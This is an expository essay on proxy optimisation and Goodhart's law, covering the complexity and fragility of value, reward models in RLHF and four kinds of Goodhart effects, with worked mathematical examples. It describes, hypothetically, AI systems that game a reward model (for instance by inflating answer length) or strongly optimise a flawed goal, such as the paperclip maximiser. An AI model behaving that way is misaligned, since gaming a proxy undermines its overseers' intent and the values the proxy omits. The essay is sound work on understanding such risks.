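# How optimising a simplified proxy can destroy the values it leaves out

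## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Proxy optimisation means pursuing a complicated aim through a simpler quantity, the proxy, that stands in for it. Schools that want educated pupils try to raise test scores, for example, and governments that want welfare try to raise gross domestic product. A proxy always leaves something out, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what happens to the missing part when someone pursues the proxy very hard. One answer, which researchers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have developed furthest, is that pursuing the proxy hard enough destroys what it leaves out. On this view, a powerful machine with an almost correct goal could produce a future worth very little.

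In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth describes a research department that wants successful research, measures its publication count and sets out to maximise that number. At first the research improves as the count rises. But the members have limited time, and they begin to sacrifice qualities the count doesn't measure, such as the significance and originality of each paper. Eventually they flood the journals with variations of the same paper, and the research gets worse while the count keeps rising.

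This case illustrates most of the subject's terms. *True value* is the full function by which the people concerned would rank states of the world, which here is research success in all its aspects. Its *components* are the things it depends on, including the number of papers, their significance and their originality. Technical papers call true value "true utility" and components "attributes" or "features". The *proxy* is the simpler or slightly wrong function that people optimise in place of true value, which for the department is the publication count. *Omitted components*, such as significance and originality, are those the proxy leaves out. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly someone or something selects for high proxy scores or pushes outcomes towards them. A head of department applies far more of it by tying every salary and post to the publication count than by mentioning the count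 once a year. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true value falls.

In mathematical treatments, a state of the world is a list of n numbers, one for each component. True value is a function u that takes all n numbers and returns a single number, the worth of that state. The proxy is a second function, û. A *subset proxy* uses only k of the n numbers, with k smaller than n, as the publication count does. A *trade-off proxy* uses every component but trades them off at the wrong rates. In Neth's example, true value is αx + βy, where the weights α and β express how much the components x and y matter. Someone who doesn't know the weights might maximise x + y instead. Neth also mentions proxies that share no component with true value, as when people care only about x but measure y because they believe the two are correlated.

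Neth assumes fairly little in calling the function "true". It may represent moral, aesthetic or prudential value, and anyone who cares about fairness or justice can count them among its components. Nobody has to be able to write it down, and it doesn't have to be unique. Decision theorists ordinarily treat two functions as equivalent if one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, as Fahrenheit is of Celsius, and some results about proxies require only a ranking of states from better to worse.

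### Goodhart's law and Russell's remark

Economists encountered the department's problem on a national scale in the 1970s. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone makes it a target. The British authorities had adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience of operating it troublesome. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person account reproduced on a blog, describes how central banks adopted targets for the money supply as a manageable step towards controlling inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The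 oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 could account for some of the decline, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart therefore remarked at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year, and it traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to one of his contributions. He recalls that he meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", and it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, but others took it more seriously. The version most people now know comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes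 a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart explains the law by how people react to a target. Once a government sets one, the people it regulates have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it. Economists call this part of the explanation the Lucas critique. The authorities also want to report success, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation they can see.

A related problem can arise without anyone gaming anything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short reply to Jaron Lanier's talk *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on the website Edge. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, Russell writes, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.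 Russell compares this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

### The premises

The argument from proxies to worry about AI has five premises.

1. True value has many components.
2. Any goal that people can specify, or train into a machine, omits some of these components or weighs them wrongly.
3. Strong optimisation pushes what the goal leaves out to extremes.
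4. At those extremes little of value is left.
5. Advanced AI may optimise that strongly.

If all five premises hold, then an advanced AI system with a nearly correct goal may bring about a future worth very little. Without the last premise, the argument is about strong optimisers in general, which could include a ministry or a company. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the name *fragility of value* to the claim that strongly optimising a slightly altered version of true value loses most of what was valuable.

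The premises are claims of different kinds, and evidence for one may not bear on the others. The premise that true value has many components is a claim about ethics, or about human psychology if true value is whatever people care about on reflection. A philosopher who thinks that pleasure is the only good will deny it. The *complexity of value* is the stronger claim that true value has no short description. True value could have many components and still have a short description, because a short rule may generate a long list of components.

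Whether a goal can capture all of this is a question about specification. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, point to engineering and cognitive limits that keep a designer from listing everything people care about. They compare this to contracts, which routinely fail to cover every situation because the parties make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking a contract through and drafting it costs money. Their example is a system that chooses what the users of an online platform see. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort and expense, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers settle for a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality.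 They leave out diversity and community well-being because they lack a usable measure of them, even though they know they care about both.

Engineers can also train a goal from examples instead of writing it down, and much of the experimental evidence on proxies comes from systems of this sort. A *reward model* is a neural network trained on human judgements, typically many cases in which a person compared two answers to the same question and marked the better one. After training, the network gives any new answer a single number that estimates how highly people would rate it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is the proxy, and each further round of training adds optimisation pressure.

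Premise 2 applies slightly differently to a trained goal. A reward model can include a component that its designers forgot to list, because the people who compared the answers may have responded to it without naming it. But the model can still learn the wrong weights, or miss something that rarely affected the comparisons. The judgements also record what people preferred when they looked at the answers, which may differ from what they value.

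We can work out mathematically what strong optimisation does to the things outside the goal once we know what the optimiser can change and what limits it faces. Suppose that the department could always get one more paper by taking an hour away from checking whether its results matter. The publication count would then reach its maximum only when no such hours were left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this for subset proxies when resources are limited, in which the omitted components end at their lowest possible level. Russell's wording is looser because it says "often" and allows extremes in either direction. A trade-off proxy needs separate mathematics because it still gives every component some weight.

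The claim that little of value is left at the extremes is again an ethical one. It concerns the shape of true value, meaning how much one component can make up for the loss of another. Suppose research success is the number of papers plus their average significance, each on some suitable scale. A department with a thousand trivial papers is then still fairly successful. If success is instead the number of papers multiplied by their average significance, and significance falls to zero, the thousand papers are worth nothing. Both formulas use the same components, and maximising the publication count leads to the same behaviour under either, so the argument needs a separate premise about the extremes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a state with the omitted components at their minimum is not necessarily a bad one. Neth, whose shorter argument also moves from minimised components to a bad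 outcome, gives separate reasons for thinking that minimising everything the proxy leaves out is bad.

"Little of value" is also ambiguous. A state may be worse than the best that the available resources would have allowed, or worse than the state before optimisation. Neth keeps these comparisons apart, and a proxy can do badly on one and well on the other. For example, a department that chases its publication count might do far less valuable research than it could have done, yet still more than it did before. The conclusion about AI, that most of the value is gone, is more severe than either.

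The premise about advanced AI is a forecast. Neth gives two reasons for thinking that proxies matter especially for advanced AI. Developers already train AI systems under heavy optimisation pressure, which will probably grow if they keep using more computing power. A system that operates across the whole planet can also do more harm with a faulty proxy than one person can. The forecast concerns the design of the systems as well as their power, because a very capable system might not maximise any fixed function. Neth's model treats AI systems as maximisers, which he notes is controversial.

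### An optimised future

The argument compares two ways a future can come about. A future is *optimised* to the extent that a process selecting for some goal arranges its resources (land, energy, labour and computing power). It *drifts* to the extent that the arrangement is a by-product of many separate purposes, habits and accidents, none strong enough to determine the whole. Most of human history looks more like drift, although armies, firms and planned economies have optimised parts of it.

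In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the content platform starts with posts in chronological or random order. Nobody chose that order to raise a score, and they assume that diversity and community well-being are high under it. An algorithm then changes the ranking step by step to raise the proxy. Their model represents optimisation as a path through possible states of the world, starting from the present state and staying within what resources permit. Along the path, the proxy approaches the highest level it can reach, or grows without limit if there is no highest level. They do not specify how quickly this happens or which route the path takes.

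Drift does not guarantee a good result, and people have lost many things they value through neglect or bad luck. Drift differs from optimisation in how a component outside the goal can survive. A professor in a drifting department may spend six years on one hard problem because nobody has asked what else she could do with the time. If the department optimised its publication count completely, she could keep those years only if no other use of them would produce more papers.

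## Complexity of value and fragility of value

Two claims support the idea that a nearly correct goal could produce a nearly worthless future. Complexity of value is the claim that human values take a long description, which gives its writer many chances to make mistakes. Fragility of value is the claim that even small mistakes in that description can destroy much of what is valuable. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, an entry in the wiki of the internet forum LessWrong, treats fragility as one part of a broader complexity thesis. But either claim could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

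### The length of a description

*Kolmogorov complexity*, named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the usual measure of how long a description has to be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The first million digits of π have low complexity even though they look as disorderly as the coin tosses, because a short program computes them. Switching to another programming language changes the figure by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

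For value, the relevant string is a program that takes a full description of a state of the world and returns its worth. Complexity of value is the claim that even the shortest such program is long. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI can get no further information from people once it is built, its preferences must already contain a large amount of data for it to act acceptably. A short instruction to study people and find out what they value doesn't contradict this, because the data then comes from the people.

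He also sets aside tiny programs that might, in principle, pick out human value by simulating whole evolutionary histories, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species and keeping one that resembles humanity. Value would then count as simple, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on a program's length and not its running time. But nobody could run such a program, and doing so would mean creating and destroying all those minds. His claim therefore concerns descriptions that people could acceptably use.

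The standard illustration of the complexity of value is a list by the American philosopher William Frankena of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, justice, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, novelty and a good reputation. The list fits in a paragraph, but it relies on readers already knowing which friendships are good and which pleasures are worth having. A programmer would have to write that knowledge out, and Yudkowsky doubts that many of the terms have simple definitions that separate valuable forms from worthless ones.

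A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure or happiness is good in itself, might shorten the list by arguing that people want freedom because it makes them happy. Yudkowsky replies that this argument works only for weak optimisers. Someone who can change a person's circumstances only a little may well make her happier by giving her more freedom. A powerful optimiser of happiness has better methods and would produce a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. A hedonist could accept that outcome, but anyone who finds it lacking must value freedom for itself, or at least something besides happiness.

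There is also a general reason to doubt that some elegant principle generates the whole list. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because long strings far outnumber short programs. Yudkowsky notes that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes has a description of 990 bytes. The actual fraction is far smaller, because ten bytes are 80 bits, so programs of up to 990 bytes can describe only about one string in 2⁸⁰, or roughly one in 10²⁴. This argument isn't conclusive, because true value is not a randomly chosen string, and physicists have found short equations behind many kinds of events that looked unrelated. It does put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a short principle, though Yudkowsky accepts that no single argument shows that all such proposals must fail.

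His comparison with factual knowledge makes the claim more specific. Learning about the world has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses and revise them as evidence comes in. Natural selection shaped human brains for problems such as finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and the same brains later worked out general relativity because that core applies to both kinds of problem. If value has no such core, a system that answers a varied set of moral questions correctly may still fail on the next unfamiliar one. Researchers can at least partly test that prediction on trained systems, whereas nobody can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of what people care about.

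### The cost of a small error

Suppose a strong optimiser is given a proxy that differs slightly from true value. It will bring about whichever reachable state scores highest on the proxy. Value is fragile if that state has only a small fraction of the true value of the best reachable state. Yudkowsky imagines an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that takes up 1,000 bytes. He suggests that an AI with only 950 of those bytes may create 0% of the value instead of 95%, for instance if the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody conscious experiences the life in question.

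The number of bytes changed is a poor measure of how slight an alteration is. Changing one character can turn a plus into a minus, so that the optimiser pursues the worst state instead of the best, while changing a long passage may have no effect if it deals with cases that never arise. The claim is more informative if "slightly altered" means mistakes a careful person might make, such as forgetting a component or giving it too little weight.

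A value can be very complex and still tolerate errors. Suppose a librarian must fill a shelf with 10,000 books out of a million. Each book has a worth between 0 and 1, and the shelf's worth is the sum of the worths of its books. The worths are spread evenly over that range and follow no pattern, so no description much shorter than the full list of a million numbers can capture them. With the full list, a librarian who chooses optimally fills the shelf with books that average 0.995. If the librarian loses a random 5% of the list and chooses from the rest, the average is still about 0.9947, because other books are worth almost as much as the lost ones. Even if random numbers from the same range replace the lost ones, the shelf loses only about 2.5% of its worth.

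A value can be both simple and fragile. For example, a man might want as many complete pairs of gloves as a fixed budget will buy, and nothing else. The true value of a purchase is then the number of left gloves or the number of right gloves, whichever is smaller. If his buyer is given the slightly wrong instruction to get as many left gloves as possible, the buyer spends the whole budget on left gloves and gets no pairs.

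The worry about advanced AI depends on human value being both complex and fragile. If value were complex but not fragile, like the list of books, designers would make many mistakes but lose little by them. If it were fragile but simple, like the gloves, they would lose everything by making a mistake, but they could easily avoid it.

### A future without human values

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that a future will "contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals. If things go well, he expects a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures and purposes he could never understand, so he isn't asking for a future that looks human. But he denies that such a future would come about by itself. If the inheritance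 from human morals and metamorals is broken, he expects that the result will very probably be dull and pointless.

Yudkowsky argues that valuable things appear because some goal system that values them acts to create them. If nothing in the universe wants friendship or variety any longer, nothing will act to produce them or bring them back. A machine that maximises paperclips won't discover that its goal is a mistake, because it judges actions only by how many paperclips they lead to. Yudkowsky also argues that the wish for a diverse and surprising universe is itself a human value, which most possible minds would lack. This is his reply to the objection that it is parochial to insist on human values, a view similar to one he once held.

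Natural selection is an obvious exception to the premise about where valuable things come from. It values nothing, yet it produced creatures who love one another and are curious about the stars. A defender of the premise can reply that people would have approved of the result in any case, because they judge it by the values that selection gave them. This reply explains the approval, but it leaves open how often a process without human values would produce something that humans would admire. Yudkowsky gives no estimate, and he says that he is stating a conclusion whose full defence rests on about three-quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias.

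*Value is Fragile* supports its thesis directly by imagining minds that each have almost all of human value. One lacks only boredom, meaning the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds a single highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time, throughout all the space it can reach. Another has the right feelings but doesn't require them to correspond to anything, so it feels as if it had made an important discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third values everything people value except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him to some extent, but he thinks a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be".

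He concludes that losing certain single components of value would ruin the future, though losing others wouldn't. The consciousness example supports this best. A hedonist and a philosopher who thinks many different things are good in themselves can agree that a civilisation without experiences has little or no value. They would probably disagree about boredom, because a hedonist who simply adds up happiness thinks a blissful moment repeated a trillion times is a trillion times as good as one. Only people who think the repetitions add almost nothing would consider the repetitive future worthless.

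### Boredom and exploration

The boredom case has also drawn the objection that any capable mind might have something like boredom, whether or not its designers included it, because an agent that never tries anything new will miss better options. In psychology, *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is a signal that helps an organism choose between actions with known benefits and new actions that might turn out better. If human boredom exists because exploration is useful, machines have the same reason to explore.

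A gambler faces a row of slot machines whose average payouts differ and are unknown to her. She should try several early on, though every pull on a poor machine is one she could have spent on a good one. But what she learns is useful only while she has pulls left, and as she becomes surer which machine is best, another test is less likely to change her mind. Eventually she should stop testing and keep playing the machine she thinks is best. The same holds for a mind that has a million turns and can choose among a thousand experiences, learning how good each one is by trying it once. It spends about 0.1% of its turns exploring and the rest repeating the best experience it found.

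Yudkowsky replies that this is the future he described. *Value is Fragile* says that most possible maximisers would explore only as much as is efficient, then keep exploiting the best alternative they had found. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) accepts that human boredom is a way of exploring, but says an ideal agent could explore in other ways. Evolution gave people boredom because it was useful, and they now want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even with birth control.

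The reply is weaker if the payouts change, because the gambler then has to keep checking the other machines. If there are endlessly many machines, she may never be confident that she has found the best one. A maximiser in a changing or inexhaustible world might therefore explore forever, but only to raise its score. An AI that maximises its stock of gold would abandon barren sites and bad methods of extraction, but it would never stop pursuing gold. It could also assign the search to a small research division while everything else repeated the best design found so far. This kind of exploration guarantees some novelty somewhere, but anyone whose experiences the maximiser had optimised might still live the same day again and again.

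### Three kinds of error

A goal can omit a component of value, as in the boredom case, or give one the wrong weight. It can also include the right components with the right weights but wrongly define what counts as an instance of one of them.

Giving values the wrong weights can be ruinous. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, lists several such mistakes that could deprive the future of much of its value, including a wrong trade-off between happiness and suffering, a wrong trade-off between similarity and diversity, and a wrong discount rate. Suppose planners treat each year as 2% less important than the one before, when in truth all years matter equally. They will accept a policy that makes next year better by one unit and every year from two centuries on worse by half a unit, because by their weights the later losses add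 up to only about 0.44 units. Over a million years, the losses actually total about 500,000 units. Several mathematical results address how far off a weight can safely be, which depends on the options available.

A mistake about what counts as an instance of a value is harder to notice. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a programmer who tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more explanation, a person living in a simulation. The programmer says that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. The goal has included happiness at full weight from the start, but each correction supplies facts that the earlier ones didn't imply, which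 is why Yudkowsky uses the story to support the claim that value is complex. The story is also relevant to fragility, because a strong optimiser that acted on any of the early proposals would fill the universe with something the programmer considers worthless.

Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three main accounts, on which it consists of good experiences, getting what one wants, or a range of goods that includes objective ones such as knowledge and friendship. At present the accounts have similar practical implications, because money, education and health tend to promote wellbeing on all of them. A civilisation that could design its own inhabitants might satisfy one account and neglect the others, for example by building machines that feel bliss but have no friendships.

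Some cases fit more than one description. The mind that merely feels as if it had made discoveries could be missing a component of the goal, contact with reality, or it could have the wrong idea of what a discovery is. People may notice a missing component by reading a list of what the goal contains, but the list won't reveal a wrong idea of discovery, because "discovery" is the right word to have on it.

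### Sums, products and minimums

As in the research department's case, whether an error is fatal depends on how the components combine. If there are ten components, each scored from 0 to 1, the best state is the one where all ten score 1. True value could be the sum of the scores, their product, or the lowest score. The table shows the share of the best state's value that remains in other states.

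| State | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component at 0, nine at 1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| One component at 0.5, nine at 1 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| All ten at 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| All ten at 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

If value has ten equally weighted components, an optimiser that drives one omitted component to zero and perfects the other nine keeps 90% of the value under a sum and none under a product or a minimum. If the omitted component cannot fall below 0.2, the sum keeps 92%, and the product and the minimum keep 20%. The product and the minimum differ when every component is slightly flawed. Small flaws compound under a product, so ten scores of 0.9 leave only 35% of the value, while a minimum depends only on the worst flaw.

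The case for scoring each good and adding up the scores is strongest when the goods belong to separate people or places. Misery in one village doesn't make happiness in a distant one less valuable, so total utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing. People also trade one good for another within their own lives, as when they take a duller job for better pay. But if the scores have no upper limit, a sum implies that enough of one good makes up for the complete absence of any other, which is hard to accept when the missing good is consciousness.

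Multiplying the components of value makes sense when they depend on one another for their worth, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest happiness, autonomy and diversity do. They write that a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could one with a wide variety of happy engineered drones. They also describe a person whose life goes well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose overall wellbeing may be closer to that of a median life than to the best lives. Even total utilitarianism contains a product, because total wellbeing equals the number of beings times their average wellbeing, so a vast population that feels nothing has zero total wellbeing. The chronic pain example supports a steep loss of value rather than a total one, however, since few people would say that an otherwise good life with chronic pain has no value.

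A minimum suits what economists call perfect complements, such as the gloves, where more of one is useless without more of the other. The organs of the body are similar, since strong lungs can't compensate for a failed heart. But if value as a whole were a minimum, and freedom scored 0.3 while everything else scored at least 0.4, no improvement in health, knowledge or friendship would make the world any better. The rule is plausible for necessary conditions but not for most other goods.

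True value may combine these forms. Suppose a score for consciousness multiplies the average of the nine other components. Losing consciousness then leaves no value, while losing any other single component leaves eight-ninths of the value. This matches the claim in *Value is Fragile* that some single losses would be fatal and others would not. On this view, which components a proxy omits matters more than how many.

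A ranking of states doesn't determine whether value is a product or a sum, because taking the logarithm of a product turns it into a sum and keeps the ranking the same. "35% of the value" also means nothing until someone fixes a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill fix one with gambles. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future is then worth 0.35 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 35% chance of the best feasible future and a 65% chance of extinction.

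For the ten scores of 0.9, the test is to choose between that future for certain and a gamble between perfection and extinction. Anyone who would demand a chance of perfection well above 35% before gambling doesn't value the components as a simple product. Many people probably would demand more. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war and little suffering. The authors' intuitions strongly favour having this utopia for certain over a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They conclude that the intuition is mistaken, but for anyone who finds their arguments less convincing, it remains evidence against very steep losses.

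### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer one explanation of how a single flaw could undo an otherwise great future. In their toy model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected product halves with each extra factor. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the collected edition of the series, gives an expected value of about 0.03 for five factors. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. A future that scores well on all but one factor can still have little value. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

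These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent, but a society that treats digital minds well may also be sensible about inequality or the settlement of space. If the factors always rose and fell together, the expected product would be one-sixth, more than five times the figure for independent factors. The number of factors also matters. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, one reader argues that if value depends on very many factors, fixing a few achieves little, because raising the future from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth still loses nearly all the possible value. Someone replying agrees that this holds for a hundred factors, but not necessarily for five.

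The model describes futures closer to drift than to optimisation, with no optimiser and nobody steering firmly towards the good. If value is a product of many factors, drift also loses most of the possible value, so avoiding strong optimisation wouldn't secure a future close to the best.

### Linear and bounded views of value

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't rely on factors. They ask how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources available. On a *linear* view, doubling the resources doubles that value. On a view with *diminishing returns*, each further unit of resources adds less than the one before, and on a *bounded* view the value can't exceed some limit. They call a view *fussy* if few futures would reach half the value of the best feasible one without a serious effort to aim for it, and *easygoing* if many would.

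On linear views, a future must use most of the available resources to achieve most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies that civilisation could affect, so an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. How resources are used also matters, because they expect the value produced per unit of resources to vary enormously, with the very best uses far ahead of almost all others. On that assumption, an optimiser with a slightly wrong idea of happiness could use every galaxy and still lose most of the value.

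Diminishing returns make such errors less serious, because a society can compensate for using its resources badly by using more of them. The authors set aside views on which returns diminish but value has no upper limit, because they consider these less plausible than bounded views. But an upper limit doesn't help if it applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe may contain a vast number of other civilisations, in which case humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line as resources increase, so the view is linear in practice.

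A low ceiling on the difference that humanity makes is more forgiving, but how forgiving depends on how the view counts bad things. Let f be a function that levels off, g the amount of good and b the amount of bad. One method applies f to each separately and adds the results, f(g) + f(−b). Suppose f treats goods and bads symmetrically and a common-sense utopia around one star reaches half of the ceiling. If civilisation fills 10²² stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, the bads amount to one star's worth. They cancel at least half of the ceiling, and the goods cannot rise above the ceiling to compensate. Under the other method, which subtracts first and computes f(g − b), the same future is nearly perfect.

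Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that subtracting bads from goods first gives an easygoing view, but they find it implausible. On that view, if millions of galaxies of goods and bads balanced exactly, adding a single common-sense utopia would raise the value of the future from that of extinction to that of a near-ideal one. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. But linear views also have an awkward implication, that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Someone who finds this harder to accept than the sudden jump can reasonably prefer the easygoing view. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggests avoiding the jump by multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off. A reply traces the idea to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and objects that it makes the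 value of one region depend on what exists elsewhere.

Fussiness is a weaker claim than fragility in Yudkowsky's sense. On a linear view, a common-sense utopia is worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible future simply because the best feasible future is so large. A comment defending the essay in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* calls it a mistake to think of such futures as barren. Yudkowsky, by contrast, has in mind a universe of paperclips, or one moment replayed forever. If the ideal is a narrow target, a slightly wrong goal will probably miss it. To show that the result would be worthless, one must also argue that the components the goal neglects are essential to value. Katja Grace and Joe Carlsmith have examined this step in later essays.

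## How a proxy and true value separate at the extremes

A slightly wrong goal does little harm if pursuing it has much the same outcome as pursuing true value. In ordinary cases the proxy and true value usually rise together, since people probably wouldn't have chosen the proxy otherwise. But a strong optimiser searches a much larger space of options, where the correlation may break down. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, considers this the closest thing to a formal argument for the fragility of value.

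### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. They imagine a regulator who can't act on true value directly and so permits only states whose proxy score reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure. Let V be the true value of a state, U its proxy score and E the error in the score, so that U = V + E.

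*Regressional Goodhart* is the effect of noise. A state can score highly because it is good or because measurement error happens to raise its score, so selecting for high scores selects for both. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall people play better on average, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. By itself, it doesn't harm the components of value that the proxy omits, just as choosing tall players doesn't make anyone less coordinated.

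In *extremal Goodhart*, the highest proxy scores lie in a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and true value no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for. Someone who has learned how much damage goes with each reading will then underestimate the damage at the top of the scale. Optimising a proxy to such extremes can ruin the values it leaves out, because observations from ordinary conditions don't show how far those values may fall elsewhere.

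*Causal Goodhart* arises when someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses whatever connected it to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training against that model produces longer answers that are no more informative. Such an intervention may only waste effort, but it also harms the values the proxy leaves out if it has side effects on them or uses up something they depend on.

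*Adversarial Goodhart* involves other agents with their own goals. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and there were more cobras afterwards than before. The parts of true value that a proxy omits are especially at risk in this case, because someone is deliberately using the proxy for another purpose. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* don't cover this case, because the language models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose.

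The mechanisms often occur together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems fair, because Goodhart's monetary relationships broke down after central banks made them targets, whereas noise causes disappointment even if nobody reacts to the measure.

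### Normally distributed error

The regressional effect has a simple exact form when V and E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a state has the proxy score u. If its true value is v, its error must be u − v, and the probability density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(u − v)²/2) = exp(−u²/4) × exp(−(v − u/2)²).

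As a function of v, this is another bell curve, centred on u/2. A state with score u therefore has an expected true value of u/2. For example, a state that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2.

Anyone who takes the score at face value will be disappointed, because half of it is luck. But a state that scores 6 has a higher expected true value than one that scores 4, so picking the highest score is still right. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can use Bayes' rule to correct for it. Here that means halving every score. If the error had nine times the variance of true value, they would divide every score by ten instead, and the expected true value would still rise with the score.

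*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern *benign*. As the cutoff score rises, the correlation between proxy and true value among the states above it falls towards zero, yet their expected true value rises without limit. Among states that score above 100, for example, the correlation is only about 0.014, but the expected true value is about 50. The scores in this group hardly differ, so they are little help in identifying the best state, even though the group as a whole is far better than average. A proxy can therefore stop being a good measure among the selected states, as in Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, and still be useful for selecting them.

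### Heavy-tailed error

The result changes if very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential curve. Financial returns are a well-known example. Suppose true value is still standard normal, but the error has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². This error also has mean 0 and variance 1, so you can't tell it from the normal error by those statistics. The table gives the expected true value at each proxy score.

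| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 |

At a score of 2, the proxy with the heavy-tailed error does slightly better, because most of its errors are small. Above a score of about 3, true value falls toward 0, the average for all states, as the score rises.

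A proxy score of 10 can come from value and error contributing 5 each, or from error contributing all 10 while value stays at 0. With normal error, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely as the error-only case, because two moderately rare events are together much more probable than one extraordinarily rare event. With the heavy-tailed error, the error-only case is about 18,000 times as likely as the even split. Scores above 10 are also much more common with the heavy-tailed error, occurring in about one state in 4,500, compared with fewer than one in a trillion with normal error.

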